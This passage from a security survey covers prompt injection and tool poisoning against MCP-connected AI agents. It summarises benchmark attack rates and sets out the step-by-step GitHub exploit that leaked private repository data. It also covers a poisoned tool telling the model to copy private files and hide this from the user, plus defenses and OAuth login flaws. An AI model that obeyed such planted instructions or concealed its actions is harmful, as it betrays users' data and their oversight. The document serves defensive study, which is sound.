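The 22.9 percent includes runs in which the secret never reached the attacker. The attacker's web server received the secret in 255 runs, or 2.8 percent, and a request without the secret in another 487. In most of the remaining successes, the agent made a call that contained the attacker's address, and in 290 runs it only read the secret file.

But 2.8 percent is probably too low as an estimate of theft. In 1,067 runs, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer without contacting the attacker's web server. A real attacker running the malicious server would have received whatever the call contained. The 2.8 percent figure measures how often this test could confirm a leak, while the other figure measures how often the agent took a harmful step.

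MCPTox stops at an earlier point, recording only the call that the model generates, so an attack can count as a success without the call running. But it counts an attack as a failure if the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, even though such calls would be dangerous in practice and made up 18.9 percent of failures.

The choice of denominator can also change a rate. Wang and colleagues leave out invalid outputs, and Shaikh and Montaruli leave out errors. This has little effect on Shaikh and Montaruli's overall rate, which would be 22.4 percent if every error were a failed attack and 24.9 percent if every error were a success. For Claude Fable 5, the same range is 0.4 to 13.5 percent, but the upper figure is unrealistic because most of the model's errors were refusals by the provider's content filter.

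These tests were automated, and no one could reject a tool call, so the rates apply to agents that run tools without asking for approval. A careful user might have stopped some of the attacks.

An experiment with many runs can also cover only a few distinct cases. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier experiment on four small models. It had 10,200 recorded runs but only 180 distinct requests, because the models were set to give the same output every time. Worse, the grading program could count a run as an attack only if its tool description was labelled as poisoned, so the same harmless behavior counted as a successful attack under one label and as normal under another. When they regraded the runs without the labels, 58 supposed attacks or attempts turned out to be ordinary, authorized work. Three confirmed transfers of protected data and one case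 of unauthorized forwarding remained.

Shaikh and Montaruli were more careful. They checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and when they repeated the entire experiment, 93.5 percent of the combinations gave the same result. Their figures are reproducible, but they tested only 45 scenarios, and thousands of runs of those scenarios cannot show how a model would respond to a different kind of description.

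### Are more capable models easier to steer?

Both 2025 benchmarks concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better and use tools more skillfully. The clearest evidence comes from MCPTox, where turning on reasoning mode raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four sizes of Qwen3.

The evidence about size is weaker. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 27.1 percent for the 14-billion version, 58.5 percent for the 32-billion version and 50.6 percent for the largest. Wang and colleagues support their claim by comparing the 8-billion and 32-billion versions, but across all four versions the rate does not rise steadily with size.

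In MCP Security Bench, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks (86 percent) and was also the most vulnerable. GPT-5 completed nearly as many (84 percent), but attacks on it succeeded 37.2 percent of the time, slightly below the average for all ten models.

A model can also seem safe because it is bad at using tools. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9 percent of the time in MCPTox and 3.6 percent in the July 2026 test, but the two tests used different attacks and different tasks. In MCPTox the model only had to write the right call, while in the later test the agent had to make the call through a working framework. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each agent worked without an attack, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1 resisted the instructions or failed to carry them out.

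The results from 2026 don't support any general rule. Anthropic's newer models were much harder to steer than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had rates of 12.5 and 14.5 percent. Mistral's newer model was easier to steer, with a rate of 43.7 percent for Mistral Large 3 compared with 21.6 percent for Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation is that some companies invest more than others in training their models to resist such attacks. That would fit the results, but they had no data on the training.

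*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for WebMCP, a related protocol through which web pages offer tools to agents. It compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of five attacks that relied on the wording of a description, three had success rates 13 to 18 percentage points lower with the newer models, and two did not change. Two attacks that relied only on a tool's presence still succeeded in 94 and 100 percent of cases. Judging wording better does not help much against these attacks if the agent will call any tool that seems relevant.

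### Scanning descriptions

A host or registry could scan descriptions for suspicious text before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for encoded text, phrases resembling instructions, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

In some of the scenarios the scanner missed, the instructions were outside the description, for example in a tool's result. In others, the description phrased the instruction as a company policy or was written in another language. The missed scenarios included some of the most effective attacks in the experiment. Descriptions with instructions in Chinese or German, presented as a compliance rule, succeeded 66 percent of the time.

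It also missed text hidden in invisible characters, a technique that Shen and colleagues list. This mattered less because no model followed such text in 209 runs.

The false alarms are a practical problem, because a 7.2 percent rate would produce about two of them if the company's servers offered 30 tools between them. Six of the nine harmless descriptions that the scanner flagged recommended another tool on the same server, which is useful advice for a model. A shadowing attack also mentions another tool, so the scanner would need to know which server that tool belongs to in order to tell the two apart.

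Programs that monitor the agent's behavior instead of the tool description have similar trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a small language model trained to recognize risky exchanges with tools. Across their 12 kinds of attack, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 40.4 to 28.7 percent, but the share of user tasks that agents completed also fell, from 56.5 to 48.9 percent.

A more promising idea is to replace the developer's description with one generated from the tool's code. TRUSTDESC, a proposal that *Weighing the Envelope* summarizes, takes this approach. For the poisoned addition tool, the new description should cover only adding two numbers. But the host needs the code, and users of a remote server usually cannot see it.

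### Full tool names

Hou and colleagues recommend full tool names that include the server's name, such as `gmail-mcp.send_email` instead of `send_email`. They also recommend a warning or a refusal to start if two servers offer tools with the same name.

Full names help only if the host uses them throughout. In the test by Li and Gao described earlier, Cursor showed the model full names but ignored the server part of the name when it called the tool. A full name also does not prove who runs a server, so a fake server called `gmail-mcp` would still look genuine.

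In the July 2026 test, 14 of the 45 scenarios reused the name of an honest tool. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks tested, refuses to register two tools with the same name, so it stopped these attacks before anything reached the model. Attacks succeeded in 16.6 percent of its runs overall, well below the rate for most other frameworks. In the 492 runs that didn't reuse a name, however, they succeeded 123 times (25 percent), which left Pydantic AI about as exposed to these attacks as most other frameworks.

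This comparison may slightly exaggerate the benefit, because for five of the other frameworks the researchers merged the two tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version whenever names clashed. Otherwise, the software would have failed or dropped one of the two tools.

Requiring full tool names and rejecting duplicates doesn't prevent preference manipulation, because the attacker's tool can have a unique name. It doesn't prevent poisoning or shadowing either. For example, a rogue server's rule about the company's mail works just as well if it refers to the mail tool by its full name.

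### User approval

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library was not the right place to validate descriptions. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the framework Haystack, regard connected servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP SDK responded to a report about descriptions that change after approval by pointing to "host-side review of tool calls", which in practice often means a prompt for the user to approve a call.

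The four hosts that Li and Gao examined (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) ask the user to approve every tool call by default. Users can turn this off for all tools or, in some hosts, only for tools they choose. Hosts can collapse the details of a call, so the user may have to click to see the parameters.

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports November 2025 tests of how seven applications handled four poisoned tools. One was another addition tool, but with a third parameter for a note. Its description contained instructions to copy the contents of two private files into the note and not to tell the user. A model that followed them would send the files' contents to the server in a call that looked like simple arithmetic.

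Cursor 1.6.45 read the files after the user approved, but did not warn the user of any risk. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue did not carry out the attack when running Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only because the model refused. A different poisoned tool contained instructions to download and run a script, and both Cursor and Cline followed them. They rejected obviously suspicious web addresses, but an attacker can get around this by choosing a less suspicious name.

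None of the seven applications systematically scanned tool descriptions. It is hard to tell how much the applications themselves account for the difference between them, because Cursor used its default selection of models and most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

How well approval works also depends on the attack. With the survey's poisoned addition tool, a user who asked for a sum would see requests to read a key file and contact an unknown address, and might well refuse. With shadowing, the user sees the mail tool they expected and has to notice that the recipient is wrong. With preference manipulation, the server's name may be the only clue. Users can also easily miss part of a long value, such as the note, if the application cuts it off.

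Huang and colleagues also warn that users who face many prompts start to approve them without reading them. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Neither they nor the benchmarks measured how often real users notice a poisoned call.

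## How do outsiders attack an agent through the data it reads?

An attacker who cannot get a server installed, and so cannot poison a tool's description, can still plant instructions in an issue, email, web page or shared document that the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works even if none of the servers is malicious. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using its own permissions on behalf of an attacker who may have only a free account.

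Hou and colleagues point out that the planted text reaches the model through a legitimate tool, in the same format as any other result. Checking what the user types doesn't help, because the user's request is harmless.

### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

The best-known example is from 26 May 2025, when a company that makes security tools for agents published Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Its researchers, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, staged the whole attack on their own demonstration repositories:

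1. They set up a GitHub account with a public repository, which contained a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal information about the supposed owner.
2. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. The server had access to everything in the account.
3. They filed an issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user can. It looked like a suggestion to give the project's author more credit, but it contained instructions for an agent.
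4. As the owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
5. The agent read the planted issue and then, as instructed, the private repositories.
6. It opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. The proposed text included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America, and anyone on the internet could read it.

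The attack worked because one agent had access to both repositories and took instructions from a stranger. Each tool worked as described, so GitHub could not have prevented the attack by fixing a bug in its server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also describes the attack as a proof of concept that uses no server bug.

Invariant Labs showed that the attack was possible with a leading model of the time, but gave no success rate and reported no real victims. A user who read Claude Desktop's approval prompts might have stopped it. The researchers say, plausibly but without figures, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

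Hou and colleagues built a similar demonstration with their own server. In the log they printed, the agent reads a confidential plan from a private repository into the user's own chat but doesn't send it anywhere else, so their example shows unauthorized reading rather than the complete leak in the earlier demonstration.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the attack at the fifth step, but it would also block any task that involves two repositories. It would not protect the software company, whose agent could read a planted issue and then query the customer database without opening a second repository.

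### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison describes the GitHub case as an instance of his "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Each step of such an attack can be harmless by itself. Users want agents to read issues, open files and post comments, and a permission check that looks at one call at a time will allow all three.

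An attacker can get data out through any tool that writes somewhere the attacker can read. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this not only through email but also through a Slack message, a Notion page and a document in the office program Feishu.

Disconnecting any one of the software company's three servers would not make the agent safe, even though each appears to supply a different one of these capabilities.

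| Change | Can a stranger's text still lead to a leak? |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the database server | Yes, of private source code or support mail |
| Disconnect the email server | Yes, the agent can post customer records in the public tracker |
| Disconnect the code-hosting server | Yes, because strangers also write to the support address |
| Keep all three servers, but remove every tool that sends mail or posts publicly | Not through these servers, but a person has to send each reply |
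| Hold every outgoing message and post until a person approves it | Only if that person overlooks the leak |
| Let the programmer fix the customer and the recipient before the agent reads the issue | Not to a stranger's address, provided that public posts are blocked too |

The code-hosting and email servers each have all three capabilities: they can read strangers' text, reach private material, and publish or send information. Listing what each tool can do is therefore more useful than listing what each server is for.

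Helping the customer whose invoices won't load is also difficult, because it requires all three capabilities. Under the last row of the table, the agent can do this task. A planted instruction might still change the wording of the reply, but it could not add other customers' records or send the message elsewhere.

Blocking an agent from sending data out protects only against data theft. An outsider can still get the agent to delete a branch or mark an invoice as paid if the agent reads untrusted text and has a tool that makes changes.

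### How common are complete paths?

Zhao and colleagues examined 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. They used a language model and three human reviewers to pick out tools with one of the three capabilities, then ran those tools in the coding application Cursor to confirm what they could do. They confirmed 1,062 tools on 370 of the servers (27.2 percent). Of those servers, 128 could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. Only two could do all three. The counts are probably too low, since about 30 percent of the servers required accounts that were hard to obtain, and others needed complicated setups.

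These counts cover single servers, but users combine servers into sets. If people chose servers at random from this collection, about 1 percent of sets of three would have all three capabilities, rising to about 21 percent for sets of ten and 60 percent for sets of twenty. The real shares are probably higher, because tools for files, web pages and email are popular and useful together, and many coding applications can read files and run commands without any server.

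Another study, by Yosef, tried to estimate how the risk grows as users add servers. He assessed over 280 popular servers and classed a server as high-risk if it both accepted input from unsafe sources and allowed powerful actions. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a summary from deeplearning.ai, he did not disclose the formula behind his estimates, so they are hard to check.

A complete path does not guarantee a successful attack. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools each, mostly from popular servers, and tried each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. They emphasize that nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The chain that fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email worked in eight of its ten trials. Another, which had to publish work plans as the name of a music collection, never worked. The researchers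 think that attacks succeed more often when the tools fit together naturally.

Agents may also move private data between servers unsafely when their workspace is risky. *MCPHunt* (2026) connected GPT-5.4 to eight servers, including ones for files, a database, web requests and a browser. In three sets of risky workspaces, some with old passwords in the code history, 19 to 27 percent of runs were unsafe, compared with none in harmless workspaces.

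A host could look for complete attack paths before the agent starts work. Invariant Labs describes toxic flow analysis, which draws a graph of the available tools, marks those that could leak data, and scores the sequences that lead to them. A graph of the company's tools would contain too many of these sequences for a warning about each to be useful, so the company would need to decide which ones to block.

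### One percent, two hundred times

An outsider who keeps trying can get past a model that resists 99 percent of attacks. Suppose that each malicious item the agent reads has a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that 200 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance.

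Making the model ten times more resistant lowers the risk, but more attempts can raise it again. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent after 200 attempts and back to about 86 percent after 2,000. The risk therefore depends on how many malicious items the agent actually reads. An agent handling a small company's support mailbox may read very few, while one that browses the web all day could read many more.

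The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. If an attacker sends the same text to the same model 200 times, the results will tend to be the same. In the extreme case, one text in a hundred always works and the others never do. Sending one randomly chosen text 200 times would then have only a 1 percent chance of success, while sending 200 different texts would still have about an 87 percent chance. The ten chains in Cursor show a milder version of this, since some worked most of the time and others hardly ever.

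Attackers can also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But defenders can learn from them too, and a programmer who notices the first strange pull request can disconnect the agent so that later attempts can't reach it.

An attack that succeeds against one company's agent may also succeed against others, because many agents run the same model and even different models share weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on others 44 to 81 percent of the time, but attacks that worked on weak models rarely transferred to stronger ones. A company that uses one model to check another should therefore not multiply their failure rates as if the failures were independent.

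Small tests cannot rule out attack success rates that are low but still matter. When Zhao and colleagues tested the chain of web page, file and email on seven model settings in 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 53 times out of 75. But if 2 percent of attacks on a model worked, 75 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in five.

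### Results for models from 2026

Models have become much better at resisting attacks written in advance. In the public competition, contestants made over 271,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 percent. Success rates against individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real outsiders usually cannot, but they had to hide the attack from the user.

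By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition had largely stopped working on the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that they succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, citing Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. This figure comes from replaying old attacks against new models, so it does not show what happens when an attacker adapts to the model.

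The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested this by creating 100 simulated tasks in which the agent has tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health tracking. The user asks for something in one field, and the last tool result contains planted text. An attack succeeds if the agent's next step is a particular tool call in the other field, with nearly exact arguments. A group of cooperating AI agents wrote the planted text and revised it after seeing how the model responded, for up to 320 attempts per task.

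| Model under attack | Tasks in which an attack succeeded within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These percentages are much higher than the competition's partly because they are percentages of tasks, not attempts. At a success rate of 0.5 percent per attempt, the best result in the competition, 320 independent attempts would produce at least one success in 80 percent of tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon did well by that measure.

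The two columns also suggest that the attackers learned. If Argon's rate in the first 150 attempts had stayed constant, attacks would have succeeded on about 26 percent of tasks by the 320th attempt, instead of 34 percent. But with only 100 tasks, part of the difference may be due to chance.

The success rate depended heavily on the attacker's model. The results above are for an attacker using Gemini 4 Argon. With weaker models, including three open-weight ones, attacks on Argon succeeded in at most about 3 percent of tasks within 150 attempts. A defense that stops attackers using today's cheap models may therefore fail once stronger models become cheap.

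Some features of the test make real deployments look less secure than they are. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defenses Google runs outside the model. They also chose harmless goals, such as recording a blood pressure reading, to find out whether a model follows planted text at all. A model might follow these instructions even if it would refuse to steal a password.

In a separate test, the researchers used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older benchmark with openly malicious goals, and left the outside defenses on. Attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded within 25 attempts in only 6 of the 80 scenarios, compared with 97 percent in the main test. The two tests differed in the goals, the defenses, the attacker's model and the number of attempts, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

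The attackers in the main test also saw how the model responded to each attempt. A stranger who posts in the company's issue tracker would usually see only what the agent does in public, but could practice on their own copy of the application and post only the text that worked.

Fixed attacks still work well against some current models. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tests agents in simulated professional workspaces, where one of the task's documents can contain planted instructions. These attacks succeeded 67 percent of the time against GLM 5.3 Flash. In one case, the agent read a note about access to an archive and wrote the project's secret passphrase into a shared folder. It also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed the attack. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote four copies of the passphrase in the same situation. A company's own shared folders are therefore unsafe sources if outsiders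 or careless colleagues can add files.

Comparisons between developers' models need caution. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions with new planted text. An automated attacker trained against Claude models wrote this text, so another developer's model may look stronger than it would against an attacker trained against that model. A recorded session can also be unnatural for a model that would have acted differently earlier in the session.

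### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to give planted instructions less weight. This is probably the main reason Gemini 4 Argon does so much better than Gemini 3.6 Flash, since Google's other defenses were off for both. Some developers now train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so that the defending model keeps facing new attacks. Training needs no work from the user and applies to every server at once. But even in the best result in the table, a persistent attacker can succeed on a third of the tasks. The test also did not measure whether the more resistant models ignore legitimate instructions more often.

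A filter is a separate program that looks for instructions in tool results before the model reads them. Developers can also change how they present the data, for example by marking outside text or repeating the user's request after it. *ActGuard* (2026) compares such measures on the AgentDyn benchmark, with agents running GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model.

| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
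|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| Marking outside text as data | 36.7% | 48.2% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 50.0% | 34.8% |
| ProtectAI's filter | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Choosing the permitted tools before reading any data | 6.7% | 5.9% |

The filter stopped nearly all attacks, but it also kept the agent from completing almost any tasks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 60 tasks, of which the agent completed 28 without a defense and one with the filter. When the presentation was changed instead, the agent completed as many tasks as without a defense, or nearly as many, but at least a third of the attacks still worked.

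ActGuard checks each action just before the agent carries it out, instead of checking the incoming text. On AgentDojo, with the same model, its developers report that 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded and that agents under attack still completed about 60 percent of tasks. This is a much better balance between blocking attacks and completing tasks, though on a different benchmark.

Good results against fixed attacks have misled developers before. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and others tested twelve popular defenses with reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr's team adapted its attacks and raised those rates to over 90 percent. A filter that relies on a language model shares the agent's basic weakness, because an attacker can look for wording that gets past both.

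### Keeping untrusted data away from actions

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions and restrict what they can influence. The last row of the table above shows the simplest version. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model selects the tools the user's request needs, and the host blocks the others. If the user asks only for a list of open issues, the agent cannot send mail, whatever the issues contain.

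This version reduced task completion about as much as a bad filter, from 28 of 60 tasks to 4. One likely reason is that an agent often doesn't know which tools it needs until it reads the data. This version also doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a tool that the request needs. For the invoice complaint, the permitted tools would include the customer database and the email server, which are enough to leak data.

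More elaborate designs, such as CaMeL and FIDES, control the data as well as the tools. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone and never sees outside text. A second model reads the outside text but cannot call tools and can return only the values the plan asks for. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against a policy before each tool call. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and the host blocks calls that would break the rules for those labels.

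For the invoice complaint, the plan might be to read the issue, extract a customer number, look up the account, and write to the address on file. A planted instruction in the issue could make the second model return the wrong number. The agent would then look up the wrong account, but it would send the reply to that account's owner, not to the attacker. Rewording the instruction does not help the attacker, because the software does not rely on a model to decide whether to follow it.

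These defenses hinder tasks that the user cannot specify in advance. If a programmer asks the agent to do whatever a bug report recommends, the report becomes the source of the instructions, and the software cannot distinguish a useful recommendation from a planted one. The agent then has to stop and ask, or leave the task undone. Hou and colleagues suggest a simpler rule that limits the passing of results between tools, for example from file tools to network tools. It prevents many thefts but also prevents the agent from emailing a file that the user wants to send. The losses in the AgentDyn test are a poor guide to the losses under the more elaborate designs, because those designs let an agent use more tools as long as the values come from permitted sources.

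These designs also don't protect the content of an answer. If the planted text says that the invoice problem is already fixed, the second model may repeat that in its summary, and the company may send a false reply to the right customer.

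## How are logins, credentials and sessions attacked?

Someone who steals an agent's token or key can connect to the service directly, with no approval prompt. An outsider who plants text has to get the agent to make the call, which the host may still block. MCP uses OAuth to limit the danger from stolen credentials for remote servers, but, unusually, the server that requires a token also specifies where the client logs in.

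### Logging in through another service

An OAuth login involves the client, the tool server and a login service, which OAuth calls an authorization server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a page of the July 2026 specification, the company's client would log in to the code-hosting server like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that lists the server's login service.
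2. The client fetches a second document, which should come from that login service. It contains the address of the login page and the address for exchanging codes.
3. The client invents a random proof key and opens the login page in the programmer's browser. It sends along its client ID, a scrambled version of the key, and the address of the tool server it wants to use.
4. The programmer logs in and consents. The login service sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code.
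5. The client sends the code and the original proof key to the exchange address, along with a client secret if it has one. It receives a token.
6. The client includes the token in every request to the tool server.

The proof key, part of a technique called PKCE, protects the code as it passes through the browser. A thief who sees only the code cannot exchange it, because the login service also requires the key.

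A rogue server can give false information in the first two steps. A malicious user can register his own client and get another person to approve it in the fourth step. A thief can copy the secrets and tokens that the client stores afterwards.

### A genuine login page and a false exchange address

In September 2026, the maintainers of the official Python SDK published an advisory about a flaw in the second step. According to The Hacker News, affected clients did not always check that the login details they received belonged to the intended login service.

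Suppose the company builds its own support agent with this SDK and registers it with the code-hosting firm's login service. A programmer then connects the agent to a rogue server that offers to summarize code changes. The rogue server supplies the address of the firm's real login page, but gives the attacker's address for exchanging codes. The programmer sees the real page and approves. The client then sends the code, the proof key and the client secret to the attacker, who presents them to the real login service and receives a token.

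The security firm Cycode, which reported the flaw, carried out this whole exchange in a test. The token had all the permissions the user had granted to the application. The proof key offered no protection because the client disclosed it along with the code. The client secret is the most lasting loss because it works until someone changes it.

Programs that log in without a person, such as a nightly job, are easier targets because nobody has to approve anything. The maintainers therefore rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for such programs and 6.5 for interactive logins. The flaw had no CVE number as of 29 September.

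| SDK line | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The flaw affects only client programs that use the SDK's own OAuth components over HTTP and connect to a server they do not fully control while holding credentials for a real login service. It does not affect servers built with the SDK, or clients that use STDIO or attach their own tokens.

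In the fixed versions, the client works out which login service to expect before it fetches the details, and refuses details for any other service. But for two components that log in without a person, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that identifies the right login service. Version 1.30.0 gives a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. An older component lacks this setting, so developers have to replace it.

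Developers also need to delete stored client registrations once, because the old ones are not tied to a login service. The owner of a client that may have connected to an untrusted server should change the client secret and revoke the client's tokens.

Another flaw in the same SDK could leak keys without any login. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes clients that followed a server's redirect to any other site and sent their custom headers there, including API keys. For two types of redirect, they also sent the request's content.

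### Login addresses that run commands

A rogue server can also attack the programmer's machine when the client opens the login page in the third step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes such a case in versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 of the coding tool OpenCode. On Windows, a package OpenCode used passed the login address to PowerShell, a command shell, without quoting it properly. PowerShell could then run part of the address as a command, with no further action by the user.

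Pillar Security found the flaw and reported it at the end of August. A month later, OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". It had already fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33, released on 28 September without a CVE number or an advisory, so the old versions were as easy to overlook as the flawed Laravel kit. Anomaly's position depends on users being able to tell which servers are malicious, and the look-alike servers of 2026 make that doubtful.

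CVE-2025-6514, the July 2025 flaw in mcp-remote, worked in much the same way, through a crafted login address. mcp-remote lets hosts that support only local servers connect to remote ones. The two projects are unrelated and made the same mistake more than a year apart.

Both command flaws are more dangerous than the flaw in the Python SDK, which exposes the accounts whose credentials the client sends, within the permissions users have granted. An attacker who can run commands may get every file and key the programmer can reach, so changing one secret is not enough. Pillar points out that checking that the address starts with "https" doesn't help much, because a normal-looking web address can contain the harmful part. The client needs to avoid the shell, which is the usual remedy for command injection.

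Many clients mishandle logins. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports authorization flaws in what it calls most mainstream MCP clients, including Gemini CLI, VS Code and Windsurf. The research had led to four CVE numbers by publication.

### Tokens used at the wrong server

Most tokens work for whoever holds them. Suppose the company uses one login service for both the code-hosting server and a small server that formats release notes. The formatting server's operator receives a token with each request. If the code-hosting server accepts any token the login service issues, the operator can use that token to read the company's source code.

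To prevent this, a client must specify the tool server when it asks for a token. This has been mandatory since June 2025, according to *MCP's Auth Hardening*, an article by the network security company Tigera. The login service can then record the intended recipient in the token, and a tool server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. The client must send this information even to login services that ignore it, and a token from such a service may contain no usable recipient. A server that checks the recipient then has to refuse the token, while one that skips the check remains open to the attack.

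The specification also forbids a server from passing its client's token on to another service. If the code-hosting server passed the token to the repository database behind it, the database would have to accept tokens that the login service had issued for a different program. It could then not distinguish requests sent through the server from those sent directly by someone with a copied token. That person could easily bypass any limits enforced only in the server, such as a ban on deleting repositories.

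A server that follows this rule needs its own credential for the service behind it. This is safer, but it allows a different attack.

### An old approval for a new client

According to Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, most remote MCP servers wrap an existing web service that has its own login. The MCP server connects to that service as one client with a fixed client ID, but it accepts many clients of its own and often lets them register automatically.

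The security guidance of the Model Context Protocol (2025) shows how this can make the server a confused deputy. A programmer connects a legitimate client and approves access on the existing service's consent page. The service stores a cookie recording that she approved the MCP server's client ID. An attacker then registers his own client with the MCP server, giving a return address he controls, and sends her a link that starts a login for that client. When she opens it, the existing service recognizes the cookie and skips the consent page. Unless the MCP server separately requires her approval for the new client, it sends a code to the attacker's address, and he exchanges the code for access to her account.

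The attack works because nothing checks whether the user approved this particular client. The proof key does not prevent it because the attacker's client started the login and has the key. Checking the token's recipient does not help either, since the token is for the right server.

Researchers have confirmed this several times in real software. In October 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) listed a flaw in FastMCP that allowed account takeover when a server used Microsoft's Entra ID or a similar login service. Entra ID does not support automatic registration, so the FastMCP server had to act as the login service for its clients. In November, Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated a related attack on an SDK that let clients register any return address. The victim only had to visit a web page while logged in to their organization.

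Large services have made such mistakes too. In January 2026, Obsidian Security published one-click account takeovers it had found at several well-known organizations, with a case study of the payments company Square. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* reported similar research by Salt Labs at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. All three allowed open registration, but each had a different second weakness. One checked the return address incorrectly, another had a consent form that other websites could submit, and the third let a malicious client use an old approval for an official AI integration.

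Salt did not name the three services, so outsiders cannot check the details, and it did not report any exploitation. Yaniv Balmas, Salt's head of research, said that MCP "changed who gets to take part in the OAuth flow" but had not created a new OAuth vulnerability.

A server can block the attack by asking for consent separately for each client and accepting only the exact return address that the client registered. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* recommends a consent page that shows the client's name, the permissions it requests and the host that will receive the tokens. The host is better evidence than the name, because a malicious client can use any name. The server must also prevent other websites from embedding or forging the page, or an attacker could submit the approval for the user.

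### What each check prevents

A client that connects to many servers also uses many login services, and an attacker may try to make it mistake one for another. In a mix-up attack, the programmer connects to a rogue server, and the client records the attacker's login service as the one in use. The attacker's page then forwards her browser to the code-hosting firm's genuine login page. She approves the request there, and the genuine service returns a code. Because the client has the attacker's service on record, it sends the code to the attacker's exchange address.

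To prevent this, the login service includes its own identifier, called the issuer, when it returns a code. The client compares this with the issuer it recorded at the start. In this attack the two differ, so the client stops before sending the code anywhere. Lauber (2026) proposed this check for MCP in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, and the July 2026 revision of MCP requires clients to perform it whenever the issuer is present.

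But login services do not have to include the issuer yet. If a service leaves it out and has not announced that it will include it, the client may continue as before. The maintainers expect to require it in a later revision.

The check also would not have stopped the attack on the Python SDK. On 31 July, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* listed that version as the only client in its comparison that validated the issuer, yet the September flaw affected it. The attacker could put the genuine issuer in the false login details, so the issuer the client recorded would match the one it received. According to the specification, the comparison offers no protection if the recorded value comes from an unvalidated source.

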